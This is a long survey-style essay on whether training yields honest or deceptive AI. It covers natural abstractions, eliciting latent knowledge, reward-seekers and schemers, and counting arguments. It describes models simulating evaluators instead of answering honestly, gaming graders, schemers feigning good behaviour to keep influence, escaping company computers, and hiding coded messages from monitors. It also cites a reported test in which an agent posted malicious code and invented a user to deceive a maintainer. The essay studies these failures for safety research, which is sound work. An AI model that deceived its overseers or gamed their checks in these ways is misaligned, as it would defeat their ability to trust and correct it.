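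Shah also described the policy that needs less computation in two ways. In one comment it predicts what a person would think of an action, and in another it predicts what the person wants. For the rater who missed the appendix, a policy that predicts their opinion would drop the finding about older patients, while one that predicts what they want would keep it. Both need less computation than simulating the room, so we can't tell from Shah's comparison whether a network would learn the judgement-predicting policy or the intended one.

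When the person judges also matters. Wentworth's post notes that people want different things drunk and sober, and that some drink precisely to lower their inhibitions. An AI system could also alter people, for instance with drugs. A policy that predicts how people will judge an action afterwards would give the highest rating to a drug that makes them approve of everything, whereas a policy that predicts their judgement beforehand would not. People can tell these policies apart by common sense, but if opinions before and after agree in every training case, both policies fit the feedback equally well.

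### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Alignment By Default* (August 2020), Wentworth argued that networks may well find a concept of what people want without special effort. The argument starts from a model that simulates every molecule of some group of people. Such a model contains all the information about their values, but nothing in it marks which patterns of molecules are the values, so anyone who wanted to use them as a target would first have to find them. Accurate prediction alone therefore doesn't give a system a usable concept of what people want.

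The same is true of trees in a molecular model of a forest. Yet many trained networks, across a variety of architectures and datasets, have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a summary of all the information about something that is relevant far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in an oak has no predictable effect a hundred metres away, because the air in between moves randomly. The oak's height can still matter at that distance, for instance to someone looking for shade. A network can't pass every molecular detail from one step of its computation to the next, so it passes on the summary.

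According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learning systems will arrive at similar concepts because a full simulation takes too much computation, and people use many of the same concepts. Shah's prediction is based on the same consideration.

Wentworth treated human values as a property of people, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple internal representation of them. In later comments, he was fairly confident that this held for the inputs to human values, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He was much less confident that it held for the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. He explained that the 70% had been for the inputs together with the hypothesis, and raised it to at least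 85%. By this reasoning, a summariser would probably have the concepts of a patient and a treatment, but might have no ready-made concept of a good summary.

John_Maxwell, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, is inclined to think the strong form of the hypothesis is false, because cultures, academic fields and even researchers within one field come up with different abstractions. A reviewer of Wentworth's post accepted that learning systems converge, but attributed this to their inductive biases as well as to the world. Brains, and to a lesser extent image networks, pick out patterns that recur and that stay together in space and time, so both learn "tree" rather than "head or thumb but not any other body part". A system with different biases might learn different concepts. The maze agents of the first section, which favoured colour in one study and shape in another, are a small reason to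 take this possibility seriously.

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth said that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world, and that conclusions about a trained system's internal organisation require a separate, non-trivial claim.

### A proxy for the proxy

Even a network that has a concept of what people want may not act on it. Data about what people want are at best a proxy, and a network that fits them closely enough will learn the proxy, including its faults. Wentworth suggested that noisy data might avoid this. Suppose the scores are so noisy that they are consistent both with what people want and with the process that produced the scores. Training a network from scratch would not particularly favor the first. But if pretraining has already given the network a simple representation of what people want, it can score well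 by using that representation, and the noise may keep it from finding that a model of the raters and the form would score better. Wentworth described the network in this case as using what people want as "a proxy for our proxy".

The reviewer who discussed inductive biases compared this to watching a stranger who shares no language with you point to one power outlet and then another. You assume the stranger means power outlets, although "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver" fits just as well.

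Another reviewer put the argument in terms of learning theory. A network needs fewer labels if the target has a short description in terms of what the network has already learned from unlabelled data. In the worst case, a yes/no label rules out no more than half of the remaining candidates, so a learner needs at least K labels to be sure of identifying one policy among 2ᴷ. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify a policy from scratch but only 20 bits given the concepts that the network already has. The minimum then falls from 1,000 labels to 20. The reviewer stressed that it can't fall to zero, because some data must still connect the concept to the task, and the network can generalise wrongly from those data.

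For Wentworth's plan to work, the data must be good enough to make human values a useful stand-in, but bad enough to hide the details of how people collected it. He conceded that no data may meet both conditions, and expected most training objectives to be so poor that a little data would expose the difference. More data also makes the two conditions harder to meet together, because enough examples average out the random noise that would hide a pattern.

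Developers might still find a suitable objective by trial and error, keeping the models that seem to do what people want. But this favours models that look right to the developers, and Wentworth expected that to be the main way the plan would fail. He put the chance of success at 10–20% if the network has a simple representation of human values. Multiplied by 70%, this comes to 7–14%, and his overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. The reviewer with the power outlets thought 10% was much too high.

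### Where Shah and Wentworth still differ

Shah responded in the Alignment Newsletter that August and broadly agreed. Networks often capture the regularities of the world even though they can memorise random noise, so he expected a network trained on plenty of data about people to learn a lot about what they care about. Little disagreement remained over whether machine learning can acquire such concepts. Shah and Wentworth also agreed that a perfect model of the ratings would be a bad guide to what people want. Both accepted that developers could not be sure of success in advance, and Wentworth thought they could not be sure afterwards either.

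They disagreed about what the target should be. Shah thought human values were real but too poorly defined to guide an AI system arbitrarily far into the future, citing how much moral philosophers disagree about unusual situations. A system that optimised for today's values would probably suit people less and less as the world changed. He preferred to train systems to be helpful, or to do what people would want on reflection, and thought that "being helpful" is a natural abstraction too. Such a target might be more durable, but the proxy problem remains because raters can be wrong about what helped them.

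They also differed on how much theory the problem requires. Wentworth wanted researchers to find the representation of human values inside a trained network, but warned that they might not recognise it because they don't yet know what kind of object to look for. Shah had written in January that he expected ordinary machine-learning research to give systems common sense. He thought the hard part would be getting a system to apply it to instructions, though putting the instructions in natural language might be enough. He was less worried about extreme behaviour in that case, because understanding an instruction includes understanding that it shouldn't be followed literally to extremes.

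But a system can understand an instruction without acting on it, as Shah explained in the August issue when discussing ETHICS, a dataset that tests whether language models can apply widely shared moral principles. He wrote that an AI system would presumably have to understand people very well to cause human extinction, so he expected the danger to come from systems that understand people but don't care about their goals. A deceptive system would also answer the test questions correctly, to keep people from turning it off.

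## The view that predicting human answers will displace honest answers

Shah hoped that networks would learn to predict what people think of an action. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, argued that the same policy could go wrong when a network's job is to answer questions. The network might learn to say whatever a person would say, even where the person would be wrong and the network has better information.

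### Two policies for answering questions

Christiano's post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) starts from a simple way to train an honest system. Developers train the system to do some job, such as making money for its owner, and to answer questions about the world. They teach it to answer using questions that people can answer reliably, then ask harder ones and hope the answers stay honest. Suppose the system buys a stock because it expects two companies to merge, and it expects this because their executives have been in long talks. When its owner asks about the companies, it should mention both the merger and the talks. Christiano wanted any information the system uses to do its job to inform its answers too, which is different from asking it to explain the purchase.

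The intended policy translates what the network has learned about the world into ordinary language. The rival policy predicts how a person would answer, which is the judgement-predicting policy applied to questions. Both do well in training if people answer the training questions correctly. Christiano calls the rival the "instrumental policy", a name he uses for any policy that answers well only because good answers lower the loss. The name therefore also covers label-predicting policies.

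Predicting human answers could displace honest answering because the training answers contain predictable errors. If labelers skip the appendices of medical reports, they will answer no when asked whether a report mentions a treatment failure that appears only in an appendix. An honest network answers yes, which increases its loss.

Christiano's other reason applies even if every label is correct. A network that needs to predict people for its main task already contains a model of what they believe and say, and it can use that model to answer questions. To answer honestly, it may need a new mechanism to translate its own representation of the world into words. A later section explains his rough estimate of how many bits each policy would take to describe.

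Many machine-learning researchers expected the opposite. After seven years of conversations with them, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists among them expected to find some way to make sufficiently capable models report their beliefs. Their intuition is that "answer as well as you can" is a simple rule. On this view, the network has to work out what is going on anyway, and predicting a person's answer also requires it to work out what that person would notice and where they would make mistakes.

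Both sides appeal to simplicity, but the optimists assume that the network's knowledge is already in a form it can easily put into words, whereas Christiano worries about how complex the translation would be. Nobody had measured that complexity in 2021. Christiano was less pessimistic than the many alignment researchers who doubted that this kind of training could ever work. He wanted to find the simplest case in which it fails before concluding that the problem was hard.

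### Shah's hope and Christiano's fear

In question answering, the policy Shah described picks the answer that a person would think best, which is the policy Christiano fears. They judged it differently because they compared it with different alternatives. Shah compared it with a system that pursues the recorded number and might seize the keyboard to raise it, and predicting someone's opinion looks harmless next to that. Christiano compared it with a system that reports what it has learned. Both could be right, because a network might learn the judgement-predicting policy rather than either the label-predicting one, as Shah expected, or the intended one, as Christiano feared.

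The difference between the two policies matters mainly when a person would judge wrongly and the network has the information to correct them, as with the summariser whose rater missed the appendix. Without that information, the network's honest answer would be wrong too.

Such cases may be rare among everyday questions, but a system that searches for plans can end up selecting them. Suppose a security system compares 10,000 plans for guarding a diamond, and ten of them would feed the camera a recording of the untouched room. A plan picked at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being one of those ten. But if the best genuine plan gives a 98% chance that the camera will still show the diamond tomorrow, and a recording makes it certain, then a search for the plan most likely to keep the diamond on camera will always choose a recording. People could reject those plans if the system honestly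 reported that the camera would no longer show the room. A system that predicts people's beliefs would report that the diamond is safe, since they would conclude that from the recording.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem through a vault of this kind. Latent knowledge here means information that a network uses but people cannot see in its output.

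An AI system operates the vault's many sensors and devices for stopping thieves. One network, the predictor, takes in the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video it expects next. Another model learns how people rate such videos. The system searches for the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating. Some of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so when the predicted video shows the diamond in place, the diamond might be safe, a thief might have left a fake, or someone might have tampered with the camera. Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on extra cameras, because these might fail against a sophisticated plan and people would be competing with their own security system.

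The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, because otherwise it could not predict a picture that the real room no longer produces. Developers could therefore attach a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as ones where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering would be obvious.

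To describe exactly how this might fail, the report assumes that the predictor and people both reason with Bayesian networks, but with different variables. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "out of the country".

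Let z be everything the predictor has inferred, a the actions and v the predicted video. One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the person's variables from z. It looks for the diamond's location and checks whether that location is inside the vault. Another, the human simulator, uses only a and v to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
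|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | The diamond | "Gone" | "Safe" |

If the training set contains only cases like those in the first two rows, both reporters have the same loss.

Adding correctly labeled cases from the third row reduces the number of cases where people go wrong, but a simulator of the better-informed people fits the new labels too. To produce such cases, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 90 and 17 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, but one that imitates a more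 thorough observer, who would have checked all hundred, gets it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack that depends on physics no person understands. Christiano and colleagues found the same pattern when they imagined AI assistants that help people label harder cases.

Their method was a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which it fails. The situation must be possible but need not be likely. They chose this standard because a method that works on systems of human-level ability might stop working soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. They also mostly set aside errors in the labels, which would further favour the human simulator. Their counterexamples therefore show only that certain methods are not guaranteed to work, not that networks will usually learn to simulate people. Christiano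 had separately proposed a translation-based test of what networks do learn, which a later section describes.

### Penalties for the human simulator

If both reporters fit the training answers equally well, developers could try to choose an inductive bias deliberately by adding a term to the loss that penalises the way the human simulator works. Training would then favour the reporter with the smaller penalty.

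A penalty on complexity could favour honest answers, because the direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the direct translator may lose this advantage as the predictor grows, because the translation may get longer while the model of people stays the same size. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the human simulator takes 10,000 bits to describe. The direct translator might take 2,000 bits for a predictor that represents solid objects, 5,000 for one that represents molecules, and 20,000 for one that represents physical fields. The penalty would favour honest answers for the first two predictors and simulated ones for the third.

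On this argument, the bias could reverse as models get larger, so honesty in a small model would be weak evidence of honesty in a large one. Christiano and colleagues admitted that the physics example was not very realistic. They worried more about messy internal concepts that people would have no words for. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis implies instead that large networks will keep using concepts close to ours and translation will stay short. The initial advantage of honesty is also uncertain, because if the predictor already contains a model of how people reason, as Christiano's argument about reuse supposes, the human simulator can use that model instead of building its own.

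Another proposal penalises computation time. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to work through what a person would infer from the video, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The lookup may be slow in a predictor with, say, 10¹³ variables, since the answer could depend on many of them. But a good simulation of a person may also require difficult inferences, and the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made.

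The counterexample is a training set whose questions need no difficult inferences, so simulation takes little computation. Some inferences, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, are so slow that neither reporter could make them, so they would give neither an advantage. Christiano and colleagues thought this proposal offered much more hope than the earlier ones, and they could not rule out that a clever set of training questions would make honesty the faster option.

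A refinement penalises the reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. This penalises the human simulator because it depends on the predicted video, which comes last. If a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips, an honest reporter can answer "gone" once the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator also depends on the predictor's result for whether the rip will reveal the theft.

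The breaker replies with a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. A dishonest reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favors it.

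In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Several entrants wanted to penalise a reporter for containing a model of people. For example, developers could train another network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal state, and penalise the reporter if that network succeeds.

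This would catch a simple human simulator but could miss a scrambled one. Programmers can obfuscate a program so that it gives the same outputs but its parts are hard to reuse for another task. A network could in principle do the same with its model of people. If simulating people is much simpler and faster than direct translation, even a scrambled simulator may be simpler and faster. It is not obvious that gradient descent would find such a program, but the penalty would favor one.

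The table gives four further proposals. The first two come from the 2021 report and the others from the prize entries.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors | The human simulator needs only the video and actions, but the direct translator depends on details of one predictor | A human simulator that spot-checks a few of those details and gives nonsense answers if they are missing |
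| Penalise answers that look inconsistent across cases | The human simulator reports tampering in one case and misses it in a nearly identical one | A reporter that also works out which set of answers will look consistent to people |
| Penalise sudden changes of answer | If a thief raises a fake screen faster and faster, the human simulator changes its answer abruptly once the screen goes up between two frames | A predictor whose internal state works like sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change with a large effect |
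| Reward answers that help another AI system | Honest answers carry useful information about the predictor's state | A reporter that hides a code in claims nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon |

One prize-winning idea addresses growing capability by training a series of increasingly complex predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalising only the difference between one reporter and the next. Honest answers may be easiest for the first, simple predictor, and each later reporter might then need only a small update to stay honest. The Alignment Research Center noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly believe that a model which is honest early in training will stay honest, because becoming dishonest would take a bigger update.

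However, a predictor might acquire a second, unrelated way of making predictions. The honest reporter would need a new translation for it, even while it had little influence on the output, and simulating people could be simpler than learning that translation. The resulting reporter would answer honestly about some matters and simulate people on others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

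Most of these counterexamples depend on the assumption that simulating people is simpler or faster than translating. Where that is false, a plain penalty on complexity or time might be enough, and an ordinary network might favour honesty even without such a penalty. The report doesn't assess how often the assumption holds. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

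### When feedback is wrong, and when it is perfect

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose a system has information x and gives an answer D when asked about a fact Y. An evaluator, which may be a person or a mechanism, makes its own best guess E, and the system earns a reward of 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

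An answer is honest if it is the value of Y that the system considers most probable. An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee who relies on linesmen makes a wrong call because they made a rare mistake. A system is robustly capable on its training distributions, which are the various mixes of cases it trains on, if it earns the highest possible expected reward on each one. Under some technical conditions, a sufficiently capable system has accurate beliefs about its environment, so its probabilities are close to the true probabilities P.

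The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some question in training,

argmax_y P(E = y | x) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | x).

Here argmax_y picks the most probable value y, so the condition is that the best prediction of what the evaluator will say differs from the best prediction of the truth. According to the first theorem, every robustly capable system is then dishonest and simulates the evaluator. Only answers that match the evaluator's answer E earn a reward, so the best policy gives the most probable value of E, which on at least one question differs from what the system believes.

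The second theorem covers perfect feedback, where the evaluator makes no mistakes on the set of training distributions, S, but makes some on a distribution σ outside it. If the training method is indifferent between the systems that are robustly capable on S, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The proof compares two goals, saying what is true and saying what the evaluator believes. Both goals lead to the same best answers on S, so a system with either one earns full reward there, but their answers differ on σ. CoinRun has the same structure, with "get the coin" and "go right" as the two goals.

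For a yes/no question, a labelling mistake is learnable only if it is more likely than not, given what the system can see. Suppose the labellers who skip appendices miss a finding there 30% of the time. These reports predictably cause more errors than others, but the true answer, yes, still earns 0.7 on average and the false one only 0.3, so the system does better by answering honestly. At a miss rate of 70%, the figures swap and the false answer earns more. In the experiment mentioned in the first section, people missed over half of the critical errors in summaries, which suggests that labellers sometimes err more often than not.

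The first theorem also requires robust capability, which is a demanding condition. A network that stays honest where labellers err loses some reward, so the theorem does not apply to it, even if it performs well otherwise. Real networks always lose some reward, so the theorem describes a limiting case, like Wentworth's argument about the most accurate policy.

A system could get perfect scores without simulating the labellers on every question. It could report its own beliefs except on findings in appendices, where it would give the answer the labellers would give. This policy gives the same answers as a full simulation of the labellers on the training distributions, and the formal version of the theorem constrains the system only on those distributions. The system might still be honest on a new subject. Whether a network would learn a general model of the labellers or honest reporting with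 a short list of exceptions depends on its inductive bias.

Other assumptions simplify the problem in ways that could matter. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which removes the translation problem central to the 2021 report. The first theorem also requires that the system's answer affect only its reward, so it doesn't cover an agent whose actions change the world, such as one that tampers with a camera.

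The second theorem depends heavily on the word "may". A training method counts as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Assuming this indifference, the proof only has to show that the fully capable systems include one that simulates the evaluator. The result gives no probability, and it would hold whether one training run in a billion produced such a system or nearly all of them did. The paper's abstract says more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But a method can respond only to behaviour and still be far from indifferent. In the seven-bit experiments described earlier, some functions were many orders of magnitude more likely than others before the network saw any data. So even perfect feedback leaves the outcome to inductive bias, which could favour either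 honest answers or simulated ones.

### Christiano's view in November 2026

Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, now thinks the danger is close. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, and Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

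In an interview that month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said the risk over the coming year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He expects that better graders, and fixes for the ways models exploit flawed scoring, will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under control.

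Christiano's worry about training resembles his worry of 2021. In Field's account, training rewards a high score rather than real help, and models are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. A network that had learned to predict its evaluators would behave this way, but so might a network that had other aims and a reason to look good in a test.

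In the lectures he cited an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code to a software project and invented another user to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was acceptable. The maintainer was not grading the agent, so the incident is better evidence that models will deceive people to complete a task than that they have learned to give their graders' answers instead of their own.

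## The view that many different motives fit the training equally well

Shah and Christiano each named one policy as the most likely result of training. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in December 2025 that reward alone can't determine which policy results, because models with very different aims could all earn the top score. Their behavioral selection model treats a trained network as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does. They expect the trained network to contain the patterns whose behaviour during training causes the updates to strengthen them.

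In this account, a motive is a pattern that favours actions the network predicts will lead to some outcome. The outcome can be as large as world domination or as small as a closing bracket after every opening one. Saying that a model "seeks" an outcome therefore only describes how it chooses actions.

### The causal graph of a coding agent

Mallen and Shlegeris's example is an agent that learns to write code by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the number of tests the code passes plus a score from a reward model. Slightly simplified, their graph of causes and effects is a chain:

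action → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term outcomes

The link from reward to influence is the training update, which strengthens the patterns that contributed to high-scoring actions. Deployment is the period when people use the model for real work. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the model's actions. One rough way to measure it is to disable the pattern and compute

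D(π₋(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)),

where π gives the probabilities of the model's actions in situation x, π₋ gives them with the pattern disabled, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

To judge a motive, one works out which actions it favours and traces whether the effects of those actions increase the motive's influence. The details often don't matter, because a capable model that seeks something only influence in deployment can bring about will find some way to earn the reward that leads to that influence.

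Motives off the main chain are harder to judge because whether training strengthens them can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent seeks a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the file, it will, but the edit doesn't change the reward used in training, so training doesn't strengthen the motive.

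### Three ways to get full marks

Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which mistakenly demands a wrong output. The reward model adds up to five points and takes one off if the agent admits to any doubts. An agent with the intended policy writes correct code and mentions its doubts, so it scores 9 + 4 = 13. Three other families of motives can reach 15:

- Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment itself or at something just before it in the chain. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, which adds a special case for the faulty test and hides its doubts because it predicts that this will pay.
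- Schemers aim at something further along, such as having as many paperclips as possible in fifty years. They do the same as the reward-seeker, but only because a model with low scores would lose its influence.
- Patchworks (Mallen and Shlegeris call them "kludges") combine narrower motives, such as "make every test pass" and "sound confident", that happen to add up to the best score.

The reward-seeker resembles the label-predicting policy of the first section, and the patchwork resembles the bundle of rules of thumb. The schemer, which has no earlier counterpart, behaves the same way in training as the reward-seeker. OpenAI counts a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so the measurements in a later section don't by themselves distinguish the two.

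The motives fit the training equally well only in idealised form. In practice, a schemer might give up some reward to copy itself out of the company's computers, or mistake a test for a real chance to escape. A patchwork of narrow motives needs a suitable one for every kind of task. When the model meets a new kind, training strengthens whatever more general pattern already handles it, which could be reward-seeking. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

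Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, had made a similar argument in 2022 about a model that understands how people train it. People sometimes rate honest or cautious behaviour below behaviour that merely looks good. A model that works out what will get the best rating then outscores one that tries to do what people want, so training pushes the model towards doing whatever will be rated highest. Cotra called this "playing the training game". Both reward-seekers and schemers play it, and the argument applies wherever the feedback has errors that a model can predict.

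### How much the starting point counts

The two missing points count against the intended policy but don't rule it out. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that even dangerously capable models won't get the best possible scores, because training doesn't optimise behaviour indefinitely. Many current models probably finish training without learning some tricks that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to Bayesian inference, where the prior still matters after the evidence comes in.

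A simple case shows how the two combine. Treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies, as Barzdukas and colleagues did, and add a penalty of strength β for moving the weights away from where they started. If policy i starts with weight pᵢ and earns reward rᵢ, the best compromise gives it a final weight proportional to

pᵢ e^(rᵢ/β).

Suppose the intended policy starts with 90% of the weight and the three rivals share the other 10%. With β = 1, the rivals' two extra points of reward multiply their weight by e² ≈ 7.4 relative to the intended policy, which ends at about 55%. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 55 and the intended policy falls to 14%. In both cases the rivals' weights stay in the same proportions to one another, because the rivals all earn the same reward.

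### Simple goals and extra reasoning

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, compared the possible priors in a 2023 report on scheming. He wrote that a schemer must understand that it is a model in training, care about what happens after the current episode, and expect that getting high reward now will help it or other AI systems gain power later. An episode here is the period whose results training pushes the model to improve.

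A simplicity bias might favour schemers because almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training could settle on a very simple one. Carlsmith thought this would save few parameters. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs to understand honesty and reward to score well. The remaining difference is in how many parameters it takes to connect one concept rather than another to the model's choices.

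Schemers also have to do extra reasoning to work out that their goal calls for good behaviour now, and to keep checking whether the time has come to stop. Carlsmith imagined a network that can perform 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the first piece of reasoning takes ten steps, it uses 0.1% of the available steps, a thousand times the fraction of parameters that a simpler goal would save. He concluded that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal.

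But one parameter and one step don't add the same amount of reward, so comparing the two fractions doesn't settle the question. Models that write out long chains of reasoning have many more steps available, so ten steps are a smaller share of the total. Developers can read this reasoning, though, so a schemer that reasons in writing risks discovery.

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), Mallen gives another reason to doubt that scheming would last. A schemer needs some computation that amounts to "seek reward only while this serves my real goal". If training never includes a case where seeking reward fails to serve that goal, nothing maintains the computation, and it may decay and leave an ordinary fitness-seeker. Carlsmith had earlier imagined someone who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine adjusts their brain to make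 them better at stacking. By the end, they might care more about bricks than about the charity.

Patchworks also have an advantage over both other families because they require less reasoning. A model with the motive "make every test pass" can act on it directly, whereas a reward-seeker must first predict how the grader will respond. However, a model with a general motive can use fast habits for familiar tasks and reason at length only about new ones. A single motive that works everywhere may also take fewer parameters than many separate ones.

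### The order in which a model learns

All these comparisons assume that training can reach whichever solution has the best combination of reward and prior. But training changes a network step by step, and each step depends on what the network has already learned. An agent that gets caught cheating a few times early on may stop cheating, and so never discover a subtler version of the same trick that would have earned reward.

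The likelihood of scheming depends heavily on whether a model develops long-term goals before or after it understands its training. If the goals develop first, training weakens them whenever they reduce reward within the episode, and developers can deliberately create such cases. Once the model understands its training, the same goals can motivate it to score well, so training no longer weakens them.

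Training might also turn an honest model into a schemer because that is the easiest way to raise its reward. Carlsmith took this possibility seriously but objected that gradient descent makes small changes, so each step from honesty to scheming would have to increase reward, and a partly formed plan to deceive may not do that. He also thought that early training would usually leave a model close to the goal its developers were rewarding, which would make that goal easier to reach than a distant one.

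Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people. He called this a subjective judgement and based much of it on an argument about the number of goals that could lead to scheming.

### Counting goals

According to the counting argument, an honest model needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can earn it with almost any long-term goal. Many more schemers than honest models would therefore score highly, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith himself relied on a looser version, which holds that because training could lead to scheming in many ways, we should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid them all. Such arguments remain common. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*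 (2026) gives as an example the claim that only a tiny fraction of possible goals is compatible with human survival.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. They took the case of a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. After training on 992 problems, the number of functions that fit perfectly is

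19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561.

Nearly all of them answer the remaining problems at random and get about one in 20,000 right. Yet real networks learn to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded a network for failing on held-out data, and found networks that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. These were close to good networks in parameter space, but ordinary training did not reach them.

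According to Belrose and Pope, both arguments wrongly assume that every possibility is equally likely unless we know otherwise. A falling die, for example, can be at any angle, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner. They also doubt that goals can be counted. On their view, a goal is a convenient description of behaviour, as when we say that a frog snapping at small black dots is "catching flies". If all the dots in its pond are flies, no further fact determines whether the frog is after flies or dots.

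That doesn't remove the practical problem. We can still ask what the frog will do when someone throws a black pellet, or what a coding agent will do when nobody checks its work. We can restate the counting argument as a claim about behaviour in such cases.

In the discussion that followed, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed that counting functions gives absurd results, but argued for counting the programs or parameter settings that produce those functions. Take all programs of 100 bits and some data points that lie on a line. If describing the line takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, such as comments that the computer ignores, so 2⁸⁰ programs produce the line. A program that stores the points one by one might need 60 bits for them, which leaves only 2⁴⁰ such programs, even counting every way they could behave on other inputs. Programs that produce the line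 therefore outnumber those that store the points by about a trillion to one. The parameter–function map discussed earlier gives the corresponding result for networks, since simple functions tend to take up more of parameter space.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, concluded that counting and simplicity are two sides of the same coin. A program that leaves its goal to chance is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness", and the bits it saves can take any value. Suppose that the honest goal takes 20 bits and nearly every other setting of those bits gives a goal that leads to scheming. If scheming needs m extra bits of machinery, schemers outnumber honest models by about

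2^(20 − m).

With m = 10, there are about a thousand schemers for every honest model, and with m = 30 the ratio is reversed. A correct count therefore depends on the comparison Carlsmith was already making, between the complexity a specific goal adds and the complexity scheming adds. Byrnes expects m to be small for very capable systems, since they will be able to plan and deceive anyway. But the honest goal may also take far fewer than 20 bits if the model already has a concept of helpfulness.

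Nobody knows either number for a real network. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over parameter space, but that researchers don't understand it well enough. The argument is therefore a reason not to rule out scheming, but we can't use it to estimate how likely scheming is. Carlsmith noted that selection can overcome enormous odds, since 100 updates that each halve the remaining candidates would cancel a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. However, an update halves the number of schemers only if they score worse than honest models, and successful schemers score at least as well.

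Belrose and Pope's estimate that scheming has a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less doesn't follow from their objection either. A network that learns to add has found a pattern instead of memorising answers, but reward-seeking, scheming and helpfulness are all patterns too. CoinRun gives their optimism some support. Countless strange policies fit training levels in which the coin is away from its usual place 2% of the time, yet the agent mostly learned to get the coin. Byrnes answers that such agents are far too limited to scheme, so their success is little evidence about models that could.

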